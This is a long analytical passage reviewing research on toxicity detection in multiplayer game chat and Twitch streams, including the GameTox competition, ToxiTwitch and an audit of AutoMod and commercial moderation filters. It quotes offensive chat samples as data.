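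In *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Games* (2025), Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues don't count profanity as toxic when it isn't directed at anyone. They trained RoBERTa on game chat with special markers for players and teams, so that it could connect lines by the same person. In the journal version, *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Game Chat* (2026), they report that this method consistently beat strong alternatives on Dota 2 and Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. It needed only about 100 labelled matches, a useful saving because studios have to label new data for each game.

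*Unified Game Moderation* (Yang, Tullo and Rabbany, 2025) describes an attempt at Ubisoft to use one model for several games instead of a separate one for each. The researchers trained a single version of ToxBuster, a toxicity detection model, on chat from two games, with a marker for the game at the start of each input. It had a macro F1 of 43.2, while two separate models averaged 40.8. Most of the improvement came from combining the data, since a shared model without the marker scored 42.5. The macro F1 is low because some kinds of toxicity are rare. The researchers report that the model identifies an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour deserves a sanction.

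The researchers also tested how well GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, could apply Ubisoft's categories to lines on which all three annotators had agreed. Among the lines that GPT-4o-mini labeled toxic, its weighted F1 for the exact category was 38%. This rose to 79% when the researchers kept only the lines that the annotators had also labeled toxic. The difference comes from lines that GPT-4o-mini flagged but that all three annotators, who were players, had found harmless.

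### World of Tanks chat in six classes

A competition at EEUCA 2026, a workshop on detecting events in text, used the GameTox messages. Thirty-five teams built systems to sort World of Tanks messages into six classes. The examples in the table come from Naseem and colleagues and from *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, by Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), whose system came seventh.

| Class | What it covers | Example | Training messages |
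|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | Messages without toxicity | "good game" | 34,797 (81.0%) |
| Insults and flaming | Attacks on a player or team, but not on their identity | "fuckin noob" | 5,925 (13.8%) |
| Other offensive | Anything else that offends or spoils the game for someone | "another rigged game" | 1,874 (4.4%) |
| Hate and harassment | Attacks based on identity, such as racism | "shut up homo" | 279 (0.6%) |
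| Threats | Threats of violence or of revealing personal details | "I will kill u" | 60 (0.1%) |
| Extremism | Extremist views, recruitment, repeated political or religious statements | "nazis" | 24 (0.1%) |

Naseem and colleagues' examples of the "other offensive" class include both swearing ("FFS", for fuck's sake) and remarks that are bad for morale ("Give up" and "Easy lose"). None of these is necessarily an attack on a person, so a system that does well on this class has partly learned to flag swearing and moaning as well as personal attacks.

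ChatGPT suggested a label for each message, and five human annotators divided the messages among themselves to check the labels, so most messages got only one person's judgment. The annotators agreed well in a final practice round, with a kappa of 0.91, but they had already discussed their disagreements by then. Reviewers may also be inclined to accept a suggested label.

The organisers ranked the teams by macro F1, and the best score was 0.704. Chance results on a few messages can change this ranking. Pulipaka's system, described in *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (2026), came fourth with 0.623. The test set of 5,375 messages contained eight threats and three extremist messages. The system found all three extremist messages, with one false alarm. Missing one would have lowered its macro F1 by about 0.03, more than the gap between third and fourth place.

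Used as an ordinary filter for all five toxic classes, the system Pulipaka tested would have flagged about 1,195 messages, 330 of them non-toxic, and missed 159 toxic ones, for a precision of 72% and a recall of 84%. It wrongly flagged that many even though it had trained on tens of thousands of messages from the same game. Pulipaka lists gaming slang among the common causes of error. GPT-4o-mini, without any training on the game, had a macro F1 of 0.413 and predicted the rare classes too often. It is a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about the best current models.

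### Models that learned toxicity elsewhere

Guragain and colleagues, who came third, compared several models before building their final system. Plain BERT, trained on the competition's data, reached a macro F1 of 0.544. Toxic-bert, a version of BERT from Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective, had already been trained to detect toxicity in online comments. It reached only 0.315, and its accuracy of 75% was lower than the 81% a filter would get by never flagging anything.

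Guragain and colleagues conclude that learning toxicity from general online text hurts performance on games because a model learns to associate words like "kill" with toxicity. This plausibly explains the false alarms, but their comparison doesn't establish it. They trained all 110 million parameters of plain BERT on World of Tanks chat, but in toxic-bert they trained only a small added part with about 200,000 parameters and froze the rest. Toxic-bert's poor performance is unsurprising because it could not revise what it had learned about "kill".

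When Karki and colleagues added 16,225 toxic comments from a Jigsaw collection to the World of Tanks messages and trained the whole model on both, macro F1 rose from 0.525 to 0.551 and accuracy from 81% to 89%. General toxicity data seems to be a poor substitute for game chat but can be a useful supplement to it.

### One message with two labels

The competition data also contains identical messages with different labels. After removing small differences such as capitalization, Guragain and colleagues counted 340 such messages, which account for 7,416 of the training samples, or 17.3%. Of these samples, 6,455 belong to messages that some annotators labeled non-toxic and others labeled an insult. Guragain and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to tell a playful insult from a real attack.

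The number exaggerates the difficulty, because it includes every copy of a message even if only one or two copies have an unusual label.

| Message | Copies | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| gg | 2,703 | Non-toxic (99.9%) |
| wtf | 208 | Other offensive (77.4%) |
| cap (capture the base) | 192 | Non-toxic (96.4%) |
| arty (artillery) | 189 | Non-toxic (97.4%) |
| idiot | 101 | Insult (94.1%) |
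| ffs | 55 | Other offensive (80.0%) |

"Gg", "cap" and "arty" make up 3,084 of the 6,455 samples, and only about 11 of those are labeled "insult". Some of these may be sarcastic, since a player can type "gg" to a teammate who has just ruined the match, but the labels could also be annotator mistakes.

The disagreement over "wtf" is more informative. Annotators called it non-toxic in 22% of cases and offensive in most of the others. Guragain and colleagues suggest that it is a reaction to an unfair death in one match and a neutral exclamation in another, neither of which attacks anyone. The annotators may simply have disagreed about whether swearing is offensive in itself, which the definition of "other offensive" leaves open.

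### A rule for finding the target

Guragain and colleagues' final system combines two language models. When both give a message the same label, which happens about 94% of the time, the system accepts that label. For the remaining 6%, hand-written rules can change the label. The last rule looks for the target of the flagged word.

| What comes before the flagged word | Type | Label |
|---|---|---|
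| "You" or another second-person pronoun | Directed at another player | Insult |
| "I" or another first-person pronoun | Directed at oneself | Non-toxic |
| A word from the game, such as a tank, a map or "arty" | Directed at the game | Other offensive |
| None of these | Untargeted | Non-toxic |

The program checks the rows from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies. It needs a list of English and Russian pronouns and a list of game words, including the names of more than 400 tanks. To use the rule in another game, a developer would replace the list of game words. The first row is close to the old pattern of "you" followed by a profanity, but the other rows add criteria for letting some profanity through.

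This last step raised the system's macro F1 from 0.6256 to 0.6441. That was the largest gain from any of the rules, although Guragain and colleagues attribute the largest gain to an earlier rule that scores single words. The increase can't all be attributed to the targeting rule, because the same step also included a correction for messages the game had already censored and some rules about the boundaries between classes.

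The gain also came from few messages. Accuracy rose from 90.47% to 90.62%, or about eight more correct labels among 5,375. So few corrections can raise macro F1 noticeably if some involve rare classes, such as threats, so the result is weak evidence that the rule can tell friendly swearing from insults.

### Trying the rule on made-up messages

A few invented messages, which are not test results, show how the rule works and where it fails. They assume that the system has flagged the word "fucking" and that its two models disagree about the message. In practice, the word might never reach the rule, because the earlier steps mainly flag slurs, threats and profanity in other alphabets.

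| Message | What comes before "fucking" | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I am fucking useless" | "I" | Non-toxic |
| "fucking arty" | Nothing | Non-toxic |
| "arty is fucking broken" | "arty" | Other offensive |
| "you are fucking insane, gg" | "you" | Insult |

A word list would flag "I am fucking useless", although the player is only admitting to a bad round. The rule handles this message well, but only because there is no "you" earlier in it. In "you played great, I am fucking useless", the program finds "you" first and labels the message an insult, although the player is offering a compliment and an apology.

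The two complaints about artillery get different labels because of word order. In "fucking arty" the game word comes after the swear word, so the program doesn't count it as a target and labels the message non-toxic. That label is sensible if the aim is to stop attacks on people, but Guragain and colleagues say they follow the GameTox guidelines, under which they class profanity without a personal target as "other offensive". Their correction for censored text treats a game word followed by asterisks as non-toxic, so "arty ***" is non-toxic but the same message with the swear word visible is offensive.

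"You are fucking insane, gg" praises a player for doing something remarkable, but the rule labels it an insult. Claude Haiku 5.5 made much the same mistake with "you" in news comments. To tell praise from an insult, a program has to work out what the message says about the target, and "insane" and "gg" are better clues to that than "you".

Those clues can also fail. A player might send the same words to a teammate who has just driven off a cliff, with "gg" meaning that the match is lost. Readers may not be able to tell which meaning is intended from the chat alone. Yang and colleagues showed ToxBuster's annotators every earlier chat line from the match but no game events, so even they could not have checked whether the player had made a brilliant shot or a stupid mistake.

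## Spectators swearing in live-stream chat

Viewers of professional video game matches on sites such as Twitch write in a shared chat beside the video. They swear at good plays as well as bad ones, and they are usually reacting to something on the screen, which a text filter doesn't process. Small studies of these messages in context found little hostility in the swearing. Larger, automated studies have measured how much of the chat is toxic, but not how much of the profanity is celebration.

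### How a crowd writes

For *Between an Arena and a Sports Bar* (2018), Musabirov, Bulygin and colleagues recorded more than 3 million chat messages from about 180,000 viewers of the 2017 Dota 2 world championship. The chat averaged about eight messages a second and peaked at 115, so viewers could hardly read each message, let alone answer it.

The messages came in bursts. Around a character's death, for example, the chat briefly filled with messages of one word or one emote, a small picture that a viewer inserts by typing its name. Some emotes work across all of Twitch, such as "PogChamp" for excitement and "ResidentSleeper" for boredom, while others belong to a single channel. When nothing was happening in the match, bored viewers copied and pasted the same jokes over and over.

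In the finals, viewers used copied messages as chants. About 58% of messages supported Team Liquid, including rows of emotes around the words "ETS GO LIQUID". The percentage is approximate because single messages were too short for the topic model, so the researchers combined all the messages from each seven-second period into one text.

*Audience and Streamer Participation at Scale on Twitch* (2020) compares tournament chat to the noise of a stadium crowd. Musabirov and colleagues think a sports bar is a better comparison, because the players get no feedback from the chat during the game. Viewers who type "322", a meme that mocks a team for playing badly, are insulting players who won't see it until later, if at all. In the players' own chat, the target usually reads an insult immediately.

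Earlier messages helped ToxBuster with players' chat, but they probably help less with viewers' chat. If a viewer types "holy shit" after a great play, the messages just before it are mostly other people shouting about the same play. These bursts of messages also distort any count of a filter's mistakes. If 300 viewers type "holy shit" within five seconds, a word list produces 300 false positives from one event, so its precision for the evening depends heavily on how exciting the match was.

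### Football fans and Dark Souls viewers

Sports fans swore online in much the same way before esports became popular. In *Sweet FA*, Byrne and Corney (2014) studied tweets about English Premier League football on three consecutive Saturdays. They collected about 125,000 tweets per match day, and about 5% contained the two most common swear words, according to The Herald. Fans were more likely to swear in a positive context than when something went wrong.

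Byrne was a little more cautious in The Press and Journal's *Football fans swear by success*, saying that fans were "much more likely, or at least as likely" to swear when excited as when losing. She added that Liverpool fans found something to complain about even when their team had just scored, so the score is an unreliable guide to why fans are swearing. Corney said that people who measure opinion from social media had naively taken swearing for anger or frustration. The neural network that rated "so fucking excited" as negative made the same mistake.

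*Catching Stray Balls* (2025), which analyses millions of Reddit posts about football, reports that negative sentiment correlates with problematic language. Football fans can still swear cheerfully, because problematic language is not necessarily ordinary swearing, and a correlation allows for many exceptions.

The closest look at swearing in context on Twitch is a master's thesis, Mihailova's *Navigating Ambiguous Negativity* (2019). Mihailova recorded 22 streams of Dark Souls, a game series known for being difficult, and used ten minutes of each. She picked out 189 excerpts that contained a conventional sign of negativity, such as swear words, repeated messages or capital letters, or that looked hostile in some other way. She then judged each one using the video, the streamer's speech and the surrounding chat.

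Swearing appeared in 140 of the 189 excerpts. Most of these expressed frustration with the game or, on the contrary, pleasure, and she found intentional hostility "virtually non-existent". Three of her examples are celebrations or praise:

- "Fucking amazing" is her illustration of how people in these streams swear to express positive emotions.
- "He's so fucking nice" is what a streamer said aloud about a viewer who had just paid for five other people's subscriptions. Viewers responded with hearts and "pog", short for "PogChamp".
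- "HELL YEAH" is what a viewer typed when an enemy ran onto the screen and, because of a bug, didn't attack. The regulars were fond of this enemy and had named it Terry.

The streamer's remark was spoken, so a chat filter would not have caught it. But a list containing "hell" would flag the message about Terry, and so would a rule that treats capitals as shouting. Mihailova found capitals in 24 excerpts, only two of which were potentially negative.

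Repetition was also mostly friendly. Of the 28 excerpts in which someone repeated an emote or phrase, 24 were not hostile. In one, a streamer recalled how proud his late mother had been of his channel, and viewers filled the chat with hearts. At its strictest setting, ToxBuster worked mainly as a spam filter, so it would probably flag much of this cheering.

Nine of the channels had published rules. Five of the nine prohibited exclusionary language, meaning words that demean or shut out a group of people. Only one mentioned swearing, and it prohibited only the "aggressive" kind.

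Despite the rules, Mihailova found exclusionary language in 30 excerpts, most of them from two recordings. In one, a viewer called the streamer "a complete cucklord". This may have been banter, but she considered it unwelcoming whatever the intention.

She could not classify some messages, such as "200IQ gamer Pog", which one viewer wrote when a first-time player finally found the way forward. The message could be congratulation or mockery, and it contains no swear word for a filter to detect.

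The study is limited because Mihailova did the coding herself and all the streams showed one series of games. She selected excerpts for their apparent negativity, so the figure of 140 out of 189 is not an estimate of how often viewers swear. She also didn't report how many of the 140 excerpts expressed celebration and how many expressed frustration.

### Bullet chats and missed insults

On Chinese streaming sites, viewers' comments scroll across the video and are known as bullet chats. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Games and Beyond*, collected 21 million of them from Bilibili and Huya, which showed China's professional League of Legends matches in early 2023.

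To test toxicity detectors, the researchers labelled 1,200 randomly chosen comments themselves, using Pavlopoulos and colleagues' definition of toxicity. They labelled 473 of them (39%) as toxic. They then further trained (fine-tuned) COLD, an existing detector for Chinese, on 960 of the comments and kept the other 240 for testing.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 100% | 1% | 0.02 |
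| COLD | 75% | 3% | 0.06 |
| COLD, fine-tuned | 67% | 65% | 0.66 |

Perspective and the original COLD failed because they missed nearly all the toxic comments. If the test set had the same share of toxic comments as the full sample, it contained about 95, of which Perspective found one and COLD three. Perspective's perfect precision would then be based on a single flagged comment. The researchers had set its threshold at 0.7, and a lower one might have caught more toxic comments but also raised some false alarms.

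Fine-tuning reduced the misses but added false positives. By the same estimate, the new version found about 60 of the 95 toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 30 of the 145 harmless ones. The published scores don't show whether those 30 contained profanity, so they aren't evidence about profane cheers. They do show that toxicity filters don't always flag too much, which is the usual complaint about them. Perspective had scored "Holy fuck I got the job!" as toxic, but it let through almost all the insults in these chats, as it had in Dota 2 players' chat.

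Jiang and colleagues then ran the fine-tuned detector on a 5% sample of the comments made during matches. It flagged 20% of the Bilibili comments and 38% of the Huya comments as toxic. These rates are rough and may be too low, since the researchers had themselves labeled as toxic 39% of a sample drawn equally from both sites.

Viewers commented most in the last moments of a match, but the average toxicity score peaked earlier, about 70–80% of the way through. Excitement and hostility evidently don't rise and fall together, which would make sense if many of the final messages were cheers. But the detector's errors may also vary over a match, and nobody labelled the final messages by hand.

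Better teams attracted more comments and also more toxic ones. About nine in ten of the toxic topics concerned the game and the people involved in it. One published example, about the team RNG, is "RNG is bullshit". The profanity is aimed at the team, but disappointed supporters may be as likely to write it as people who dislike the team.

### Emotes as context

An emote can show the tone of a message, as a laughing emoji can in a tweet. *ToxiTwitch* (Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi, 2026) tested whether programs can use this clue. It used 500 comments each from the Twitch channels HasanAbi, which is mostly political talk, and LolTyler1, which shows League of Legends.

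The researchers chose the 1,000 comments from those an existing classifier had flagged as toxic, favouring ones with more emotes. Three coders labelled every comment, looking up emotes they didn't know, and the majority decided. Only 7.8% of the HasanAbi comments and 23% of the LolTyler1 comments were toxic, so the classifier had mislabelled the rest. It had been trained on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements written by a language model, which presumably look little like Twitch chat.

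The researchers next asked two small language models, Llama 3 8B and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1, whether a Twitch moderator should remove the comments. Llama could explain 93 of 100 emotes that work everywhere on Twitch, but at most 23% of those specific to either channel. Over 80% of the emotes in the comments were channel-specific, so the researchers had another program describe each channel emote's picture and added the description to the prompt.

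The table shows the effect. The counts of false positives are estimates from the published precision, recall and share of toxic comments.

| Channel and model | Precision without descriptions | Precision with descriptions | False positives without | False positives with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HasanAbi, Llama | 30% | 31% | about 75 | about 75 |
| HasanAbi, DeepSeek | 25% | 26% | about 105 | about 100 |
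| LolTyler1, Llama | 37% | 38% | about 175 | about 160 |
| LolTyler1, DeepSeek | 32% | 36% | about 215 | about 165 |

Only DeepSeek improved much, and only on LolTyler1. Its false positives fell by almost a quarter, but it also missed about eight more toxic comments. In every case, most of the comments the models flagged were still harmless. Current models are far stronger than these two and may know more emotes, but a channel's private jokes are hard to learn from outside the channel.

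Training on the coders' labels worked better. ToxiTwitch, the system the paper is named after, uses Llama to turn each comment into a list of numbers and a simple classifier to label the comment from those numbers. To explain a channel's emote, it adds the three Twitch-wide emotes that viewers use most similarly. Adding these emotes raised precision from 64% to 74% on HasanAbi and from 61% to 70% on LolTyler1, and raised recall by seven points on both. If these scores are for the toxic class, adding the emotes removed roughly 30% of the false positives.

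The difference between the 64% and Llama's 30% should not be attributed entirely to the training. The accuracy figures published with the 64% don't fit a test in which only 7.8% of comments are toxic. Either the test contained a much larger share of toxic comments, which makes high precision easier to reach, or the scores are averages over toxic and non-toxic comments. The comparison with and without emotes doesn't have this problem, because both versions were given the same kind of test.

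Ansari and colleagues also ran the finished ToxiTwitch system on chat from other days until it had flagged 200 messages and left 200 unflagged on each channel, and then had people label them. Its precision was 63% on HasanAbi and 61% on LolTyler1, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. Detoxify's precision on the same messages was 45% and 38%. ToxiTwitch's recall of 87% and 88% is probably too high, because half the messages in this test were ones it had flagged. In a real chat, a much larger share of messages would be unflagged, and they would include more missed insults.

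Emotes can also conceal abuse. Kim and colleagues (2022), cited by Ansari and colleagues, found 196,448 additional toxic messages on Twitch by looking for emotes that stood in for letters or words. A filter that ignores emotes, or treats them all as playful, will miss these messages.

### A category for swearing

Twitch has its own classification of harmful messages for its automatic filter, AutoMod. Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, applied this classification to about 20 million messages from 4,452 streams of 14 games. They used Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, and gave it each message along with the previous ten seconds of chat. The model first classified each message as toxic or not, then gave toxic ones a main label and usually a second one.

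Phi-4 labelled 2.4% of the messages toxic. The table shows how it labelled those.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Main label | Second label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Threats and calls for violence (aggression); insults and name-calling (bullying) | "bro you are the most useless supp ever" | 75.6% | 12.7% |
| Discrimination and slurs | Hatred or prejudice based on disability, sex, gender, sexuality, race, ethnicity or religion | "you are redneck white" | 12.0% | 9.5% |
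| Profanity | Swear words | "fu ck" | 10.0% | 53.0% |
| Sexual content | Sexual acts, anatomy | "unbutton your pants just a lil bit" | 2.4% | 4.2% |

Three of Twitch's four categories (harassment, discrimination and sexual content) depend at least partly on what a message says, while profanity depends only on whether it contains a swear word. A program that labels "Fuck yeah" after a winning goal as profanity is therefore correct, even though the message harms nobody. A study that treats all four categories as toxic counts that cheer in its toxicity rate.

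The profanity category suits a streamer who wants to ban swearing, but including it makes the toxicity total a poor measure of how badly viewers treat each other. Fuchs and colleagues largely avoid this problem by reporting the categories separately. They conclude that harassment is the most common form of toxicity and that viewers mostly use profanity to intensify it.

Their own check on the labels casts some doubt on that conclusion. Three game researchers labelled 100 of the messages, half of which Phi-4 had labelled toxic. They agreed with the model about as well as with each other on whether a message was toxic, with average kappas of 0.53 and 0.55. Agreement on the type of toxicity was lower, at 0.42 with the model and 0.32 among themselves. In 30.6% of the disagreements about type, the model had chosen bullying where a person had chosen profanity.

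The 30.6% is based on only 50 toxic messages, so it represents a few dozen judgments at most. But it concerns the most common combination of labels in the whole collection. Phi-4 labelled 43% of the toxic messages as mainly bullying and secondarily profanity, and an unknown share of these may be swearing that bullied nobody. Fuchs and colleagues attribute at least part of the problem to Twitch's categories, which they find hard to tell apart in practice. That is fair, although a message can also fit both categories fully, since "you fucking idiot" is both an insult and profanity.

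The model may also have made the opposite error and left harmless swearing unlabelled. It gave a profanity label of either kind to 63% of the toxic messages, or about 1.5% of all messages, whereas two swear words alone appeared in about 5% of the football tweets. The gap may exist because Twitch messages are shorter, with less room for profanity, and because the researchers could collect only messages that AutoMod and human moderators had not removed. Phi-4 may also have labelled many cheers containing swear words as non-toxic, even though its instructions included swearing among the harmful categories. Nobody counted the swear words in the messages it labelled non-toxic, so the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

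The 2.4% is also hard to compare with the 20% and 38% from the Chinese sites, because the definitions, detectors and languages all differ, and the moderation may differ too. A gap this large could exist even if the two audiences were equally rude.

None of these studies measures what share of the profanity in live chat is celebration. Phi-4's 10% is not that share, because the profanity category mixes cheers with complaints about the game, and other cheers may be classified as bullying or non-toxic. To measure it, researchers could randomly sample chat messages that contain a listed word and have people label the function of each one, as Holgate and colleagues did for tweets. The annotators would need to see the video, and the sample would have to include the messages that Twitch's filter blocked, which are missing from the public record of a stream.

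## An audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Outsiders can test AutoMod, Twitch's automatic filter, by sending it their own messages, since they can't see which messages it has held back in other people's chats. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent it more than 107,000 comments that were already labelled. It caught 22% of the hateful comments and let 84% of the harmless ones through. But it flagged nearly all of the friendly or educational sentences they tried that were built around sensitive words.

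### A model with word lists around it

Twitch launched AutoMod in December 2016. According to Twitch's *Moderators are the sword now AutoMod is the shield* (2016), a streamer chose one of four levels, which set how aggressively AutoMod held back messages. Twitch also banned a list of words across the site. Petrocelli (2017) announced on the company's blog that this list would become AutoMod's "Level 0". From then on, AutoMod also looked for misspelled versions of the banned words, and a channel's moderators could approve held messages.

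AutoMod now uses machine learning, and its levels run from 0 (no filtering) to 4 (the strongest). Streamers can add terms to block and terms to let through the filter, according to Twitch's *Moderation and Safety*. A Twitch representative told Digiday that over 80% of channels use AutoMod (*As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven*).

### Bots in private channels

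Shukla and colleagues set up channels that nobody else could see, so no viewer had to read the hateful messages. One bot typed messages into the chat, and a second recorded the ones that appeared. A third recorded the ones AutoMod held, along with the category and words that triggered the hold. Twitch kept banning the bots, and the team used 30 accounts. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they sent about 300,000 messages, presumably resending many of the comments under different settings.

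Some messages reached neither of the recording bots. Most of these contained specific slurs, and the researchers suspect that a site-wide filter removed them before AutoMod processed them. Two spellings of the n-word appeared almost 800 times in these messages. The published results count the messages as caught, so they reflect the combined effect of AutoMod and what is probably a word list.

The team switched on only the filters for discrimination, which cover disability; sexuality and gender; misogyny; and race, ethnicity and religion, and set them to level 4 in most tests. They left the profanity filter off, so the audit can't show how that filter treats a cheer such as "fuck yeah".

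### What AutoMod caught

| Collection | Contents | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Statements about minority groups, written by GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Tweets from hate groups and their followers, plus harmless tweets | 6% | 3% |
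| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, a deliberately hard test, AutoMod flagged hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so a flag gave no information about whether a message was hateful. Judging by the sizes of the collections, DynaHate supplied about three quarters of the hateful messages AutoMod caught and four fifths of its false positives. Without DynaHate, AutoMod would have caught about 9% of the hateful messages and flagged about 5% of the harmless ones.

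The SBIC figures probably understate AutoMod's accuracy a little. The researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, and treated all the others as harmless, including posts that most annotators had found offensive. Some of the 9% may therefore be correct flags. A post can also be offensive without attacking a group, and a discrimination filter isn't meant to catch such posts. But when the researchers tested only SBIC posts aimed at a group, with the matching filter switched on, AutoMod still caught just 17% to 32% of them.

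About 56% of AutoMod's flags were correct, but nearly half of the test messages were hateful, a much higher share than in ordinary chat. On ToxiGen, AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages and flagged 2% of the rest. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 chat messages were hateful, it would flag 22 hateful messages and 198 harmless ones, so only one flag in ten would be correct.

Stricter settings hardly helped. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod caught 5.3% of the hateful tweets at level 1 and 6.4% at level 4.

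### Swear words among the errors

Shukla and colleagues used Llama 3.3, a language model, to check AutoMod's errors for swear words. The model found none in 89.8% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed, but it found some in nearly 73% of the false positives on DynaHate. The researchers take this as a hint that AutoMod relies heavily on swear words.

This evidence is only a hint. About half of the missed messages came from ToxiGen, a dataset built to collect hate without obvious offensive words, so the 89.8% partly reflects the choice of test material. The 73% is hard to interpret without the same figure for the harmless DynaHate messages that AutoMod let through, which the audit doesn't give. If 70% of those also contained profanity, swear words would explain very little about why AutoMod blocked the others.

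The researchers also call the missed messages without profanity "implicitly hateful". But some of them may be quite explicit, since someone can demand, without swearing, that a religious group be driven out of the country.

### The same joke with a slur

Changing one word and keeping the rest of the message is a better test of what AutoMod responds to. The researchers took 110 SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed and checked by hand that they were offensive but contained no slurs. When they replaced the name of each group with a slur for that group, AutoMod caught all 110 posts.

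One of the posts is a joke whose punchline is that slow Black people are in jail. AutoMod allowed the version that said "black people" but flagged the one that used the n-word. The stereotype is the same in both versions, so the slur must have caused the flag.

AutoMod was right to flag the edited posts, because Twitch's rules ban hateful slurs, but it should have flagged the originals too. The experiment shows that a slur was enough to trigger a flag in these posts, but not that AutoMod flags only posts with slurs, since the researchers had chosen posts it was known to miss. The site-wide filter, which uses a list of banned words, may also have removed some of the edited posts and so contributed to the perfect score.

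### Friendly sentences with sensitive words

Twitch's written rules let people use certain words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment when such intent is clear", even if those words might otherwise break the rules.

To test whether AutoMod follows this rule, Shukla and colleagues picked 20 sensitive words and phrases from SBIC, none of them slurs. They gave GPT-4o the rule and asked it for positive, educational or neutral sentences containing each one. These included "We are a group of strong independent bitches and we get things done" and "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way".

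AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at level 2, which Twitch calls "some filtering", and 98.5% at level 4. In the paper's abstract, AutoMod blocks "up to 89.5%" of such sentences, but the level 4 figure is higher. The level 4 figure is also the better one to compare with the other results, most of which come from that level. The 89.5% may be closer to what viewers encounter on a channel with moderate settings.

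The prompt specified ten sentences per phrase, which would make 200. Both percentages fit that total exactly, at 179 and 197 flagged sentences. If so, moving from level 2 to level 4 added 18 false positives among 200 harmless sentences. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the same change raised the share of hateful tweets caught from 6.3% to 6.4%.

The test's 200 sentences use only 20 phrases, ten sentences each, so they provide less evidence than 200 unrelated sentences would. If AutoMod flagged 18 of the phrases wherever they occurred and ignored the other two, it would flag 180 sentences, almost exactly the result at level 2. The researchers also chose the phrases by hand, so another 20 could have given a very different percentage. The 89.5% is not AutoMod's error rate on harmless chat in general.

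Few viewers would type a full sentence about educating people on the dangers of ISIS, as a language model did for one of the examples. This matters less than it may seem, because such sentences state their good intentions at length and so should be easier to recognise as harmless than three words of real chat. A filter that fails on them is unlikely to do better with "love you bitches".

Twitch has a partial defence, because its written rule concerns what it punishes people for, whereas AutoMod only holds a message for a moderator, who can approve it. But in a busy chat, a joke that appears a minute late no longer fits the conversation, and some channels have no moderator watching. Streamers can add "gay" to their permitted terms, but as Shukla and colleagues point out, this could also let abusive messages through.

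### No conversation to go by

The researchers sent almost every message on its own, so the audit provides little evidence about banter, which depends on who is talking to whom. They ran one small test of whether AutoMod uses earlier messages. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful posts when the researchers sent only those, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless ones. Changing the order of the messages also made no difference.

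The mixed posts were unrelated, so even a filter that considered earlier lines might have found nothing useful in them. Still, such a filter would probably have changed at least one decision. A fuller test would replay real chat. USC Viterbi's *Cooling Down the Hot Takes on Twitch* (2023) describes a collection that could help, with 4,583 Twitch comments that human moderators had acted on.

### Language models given Twitch's rules

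Shukla and colleagues also gave Twitch's rules on hateful conduct to seven language models, ranging from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, and asked them to judge a balanced sample of 10,000 messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod on the same sample. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.79, and AutoMod's was 0.34.

The researchers don't report how many harmless messages the models flagged, but the share can be estimated from recall and F1 on a balanced sample. The models flagged roughly 19% to 37% of harmless messages, compared with about 16% for AutoMod. They are much better at finding hate, but a streamer who switched to one of them might see more false positives. There are no results for the models on the friendly sentences, where AutoMod did worst. The comparison also leaves out speed, which is important in live chat.

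### Five commercial services

Other deployed filters have similar faults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests of five services that websites use to screen messages, including Perspective. The table compares the services' results on ToxiGen with those on HateXplain, a collection of short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit.

| Filter | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed |
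|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | about 54% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |
| AutoMod | 2% | 93% | not tested | not tested |

The 54% figure for OpenAI is an estimate. Hartmann and colleagues give 33%, but that doesn't fit the 70% accuracy they report for the same test.

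Any imperfect filter misses some hate and flags some harmless messages. An operator can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but these results show why that may not be enough. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen, which suggests that its threshold was too high, but it also flagged 42% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, which suggests that the threshold was too low. No single threshold fixes both problems because the score depends too much on whether a message contains certain words, so hateful messages without them score too low and harmless messages with them score too high.

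AutoMod missed more of the hate in ToxiGen than any of the five services, but the two teams used different samples, and Shukla and colleagues relied partly on another classifier for their labels. On SBIC, OpenAI's service and AutoMod each flagged 9% of the harmless posts, but OpenAI's service caught 47% of the hateful ones, while AutoMod caught 19%. The teams also separated hateful from harmless posts differently on SBIC, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference.

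### Names of groups as warning signs

For the commercial services, the misleading words were often the names of groups. Hartmann and colleagues replaced a minority group's name in a sentence with the name of the corresponding majority and compared the scores, which run from 0 to 1. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral group names they tested were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on similar data could easily learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity, much as classifiers trained on Founta did with swear words.

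Google's service gave the most extreme result, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements.

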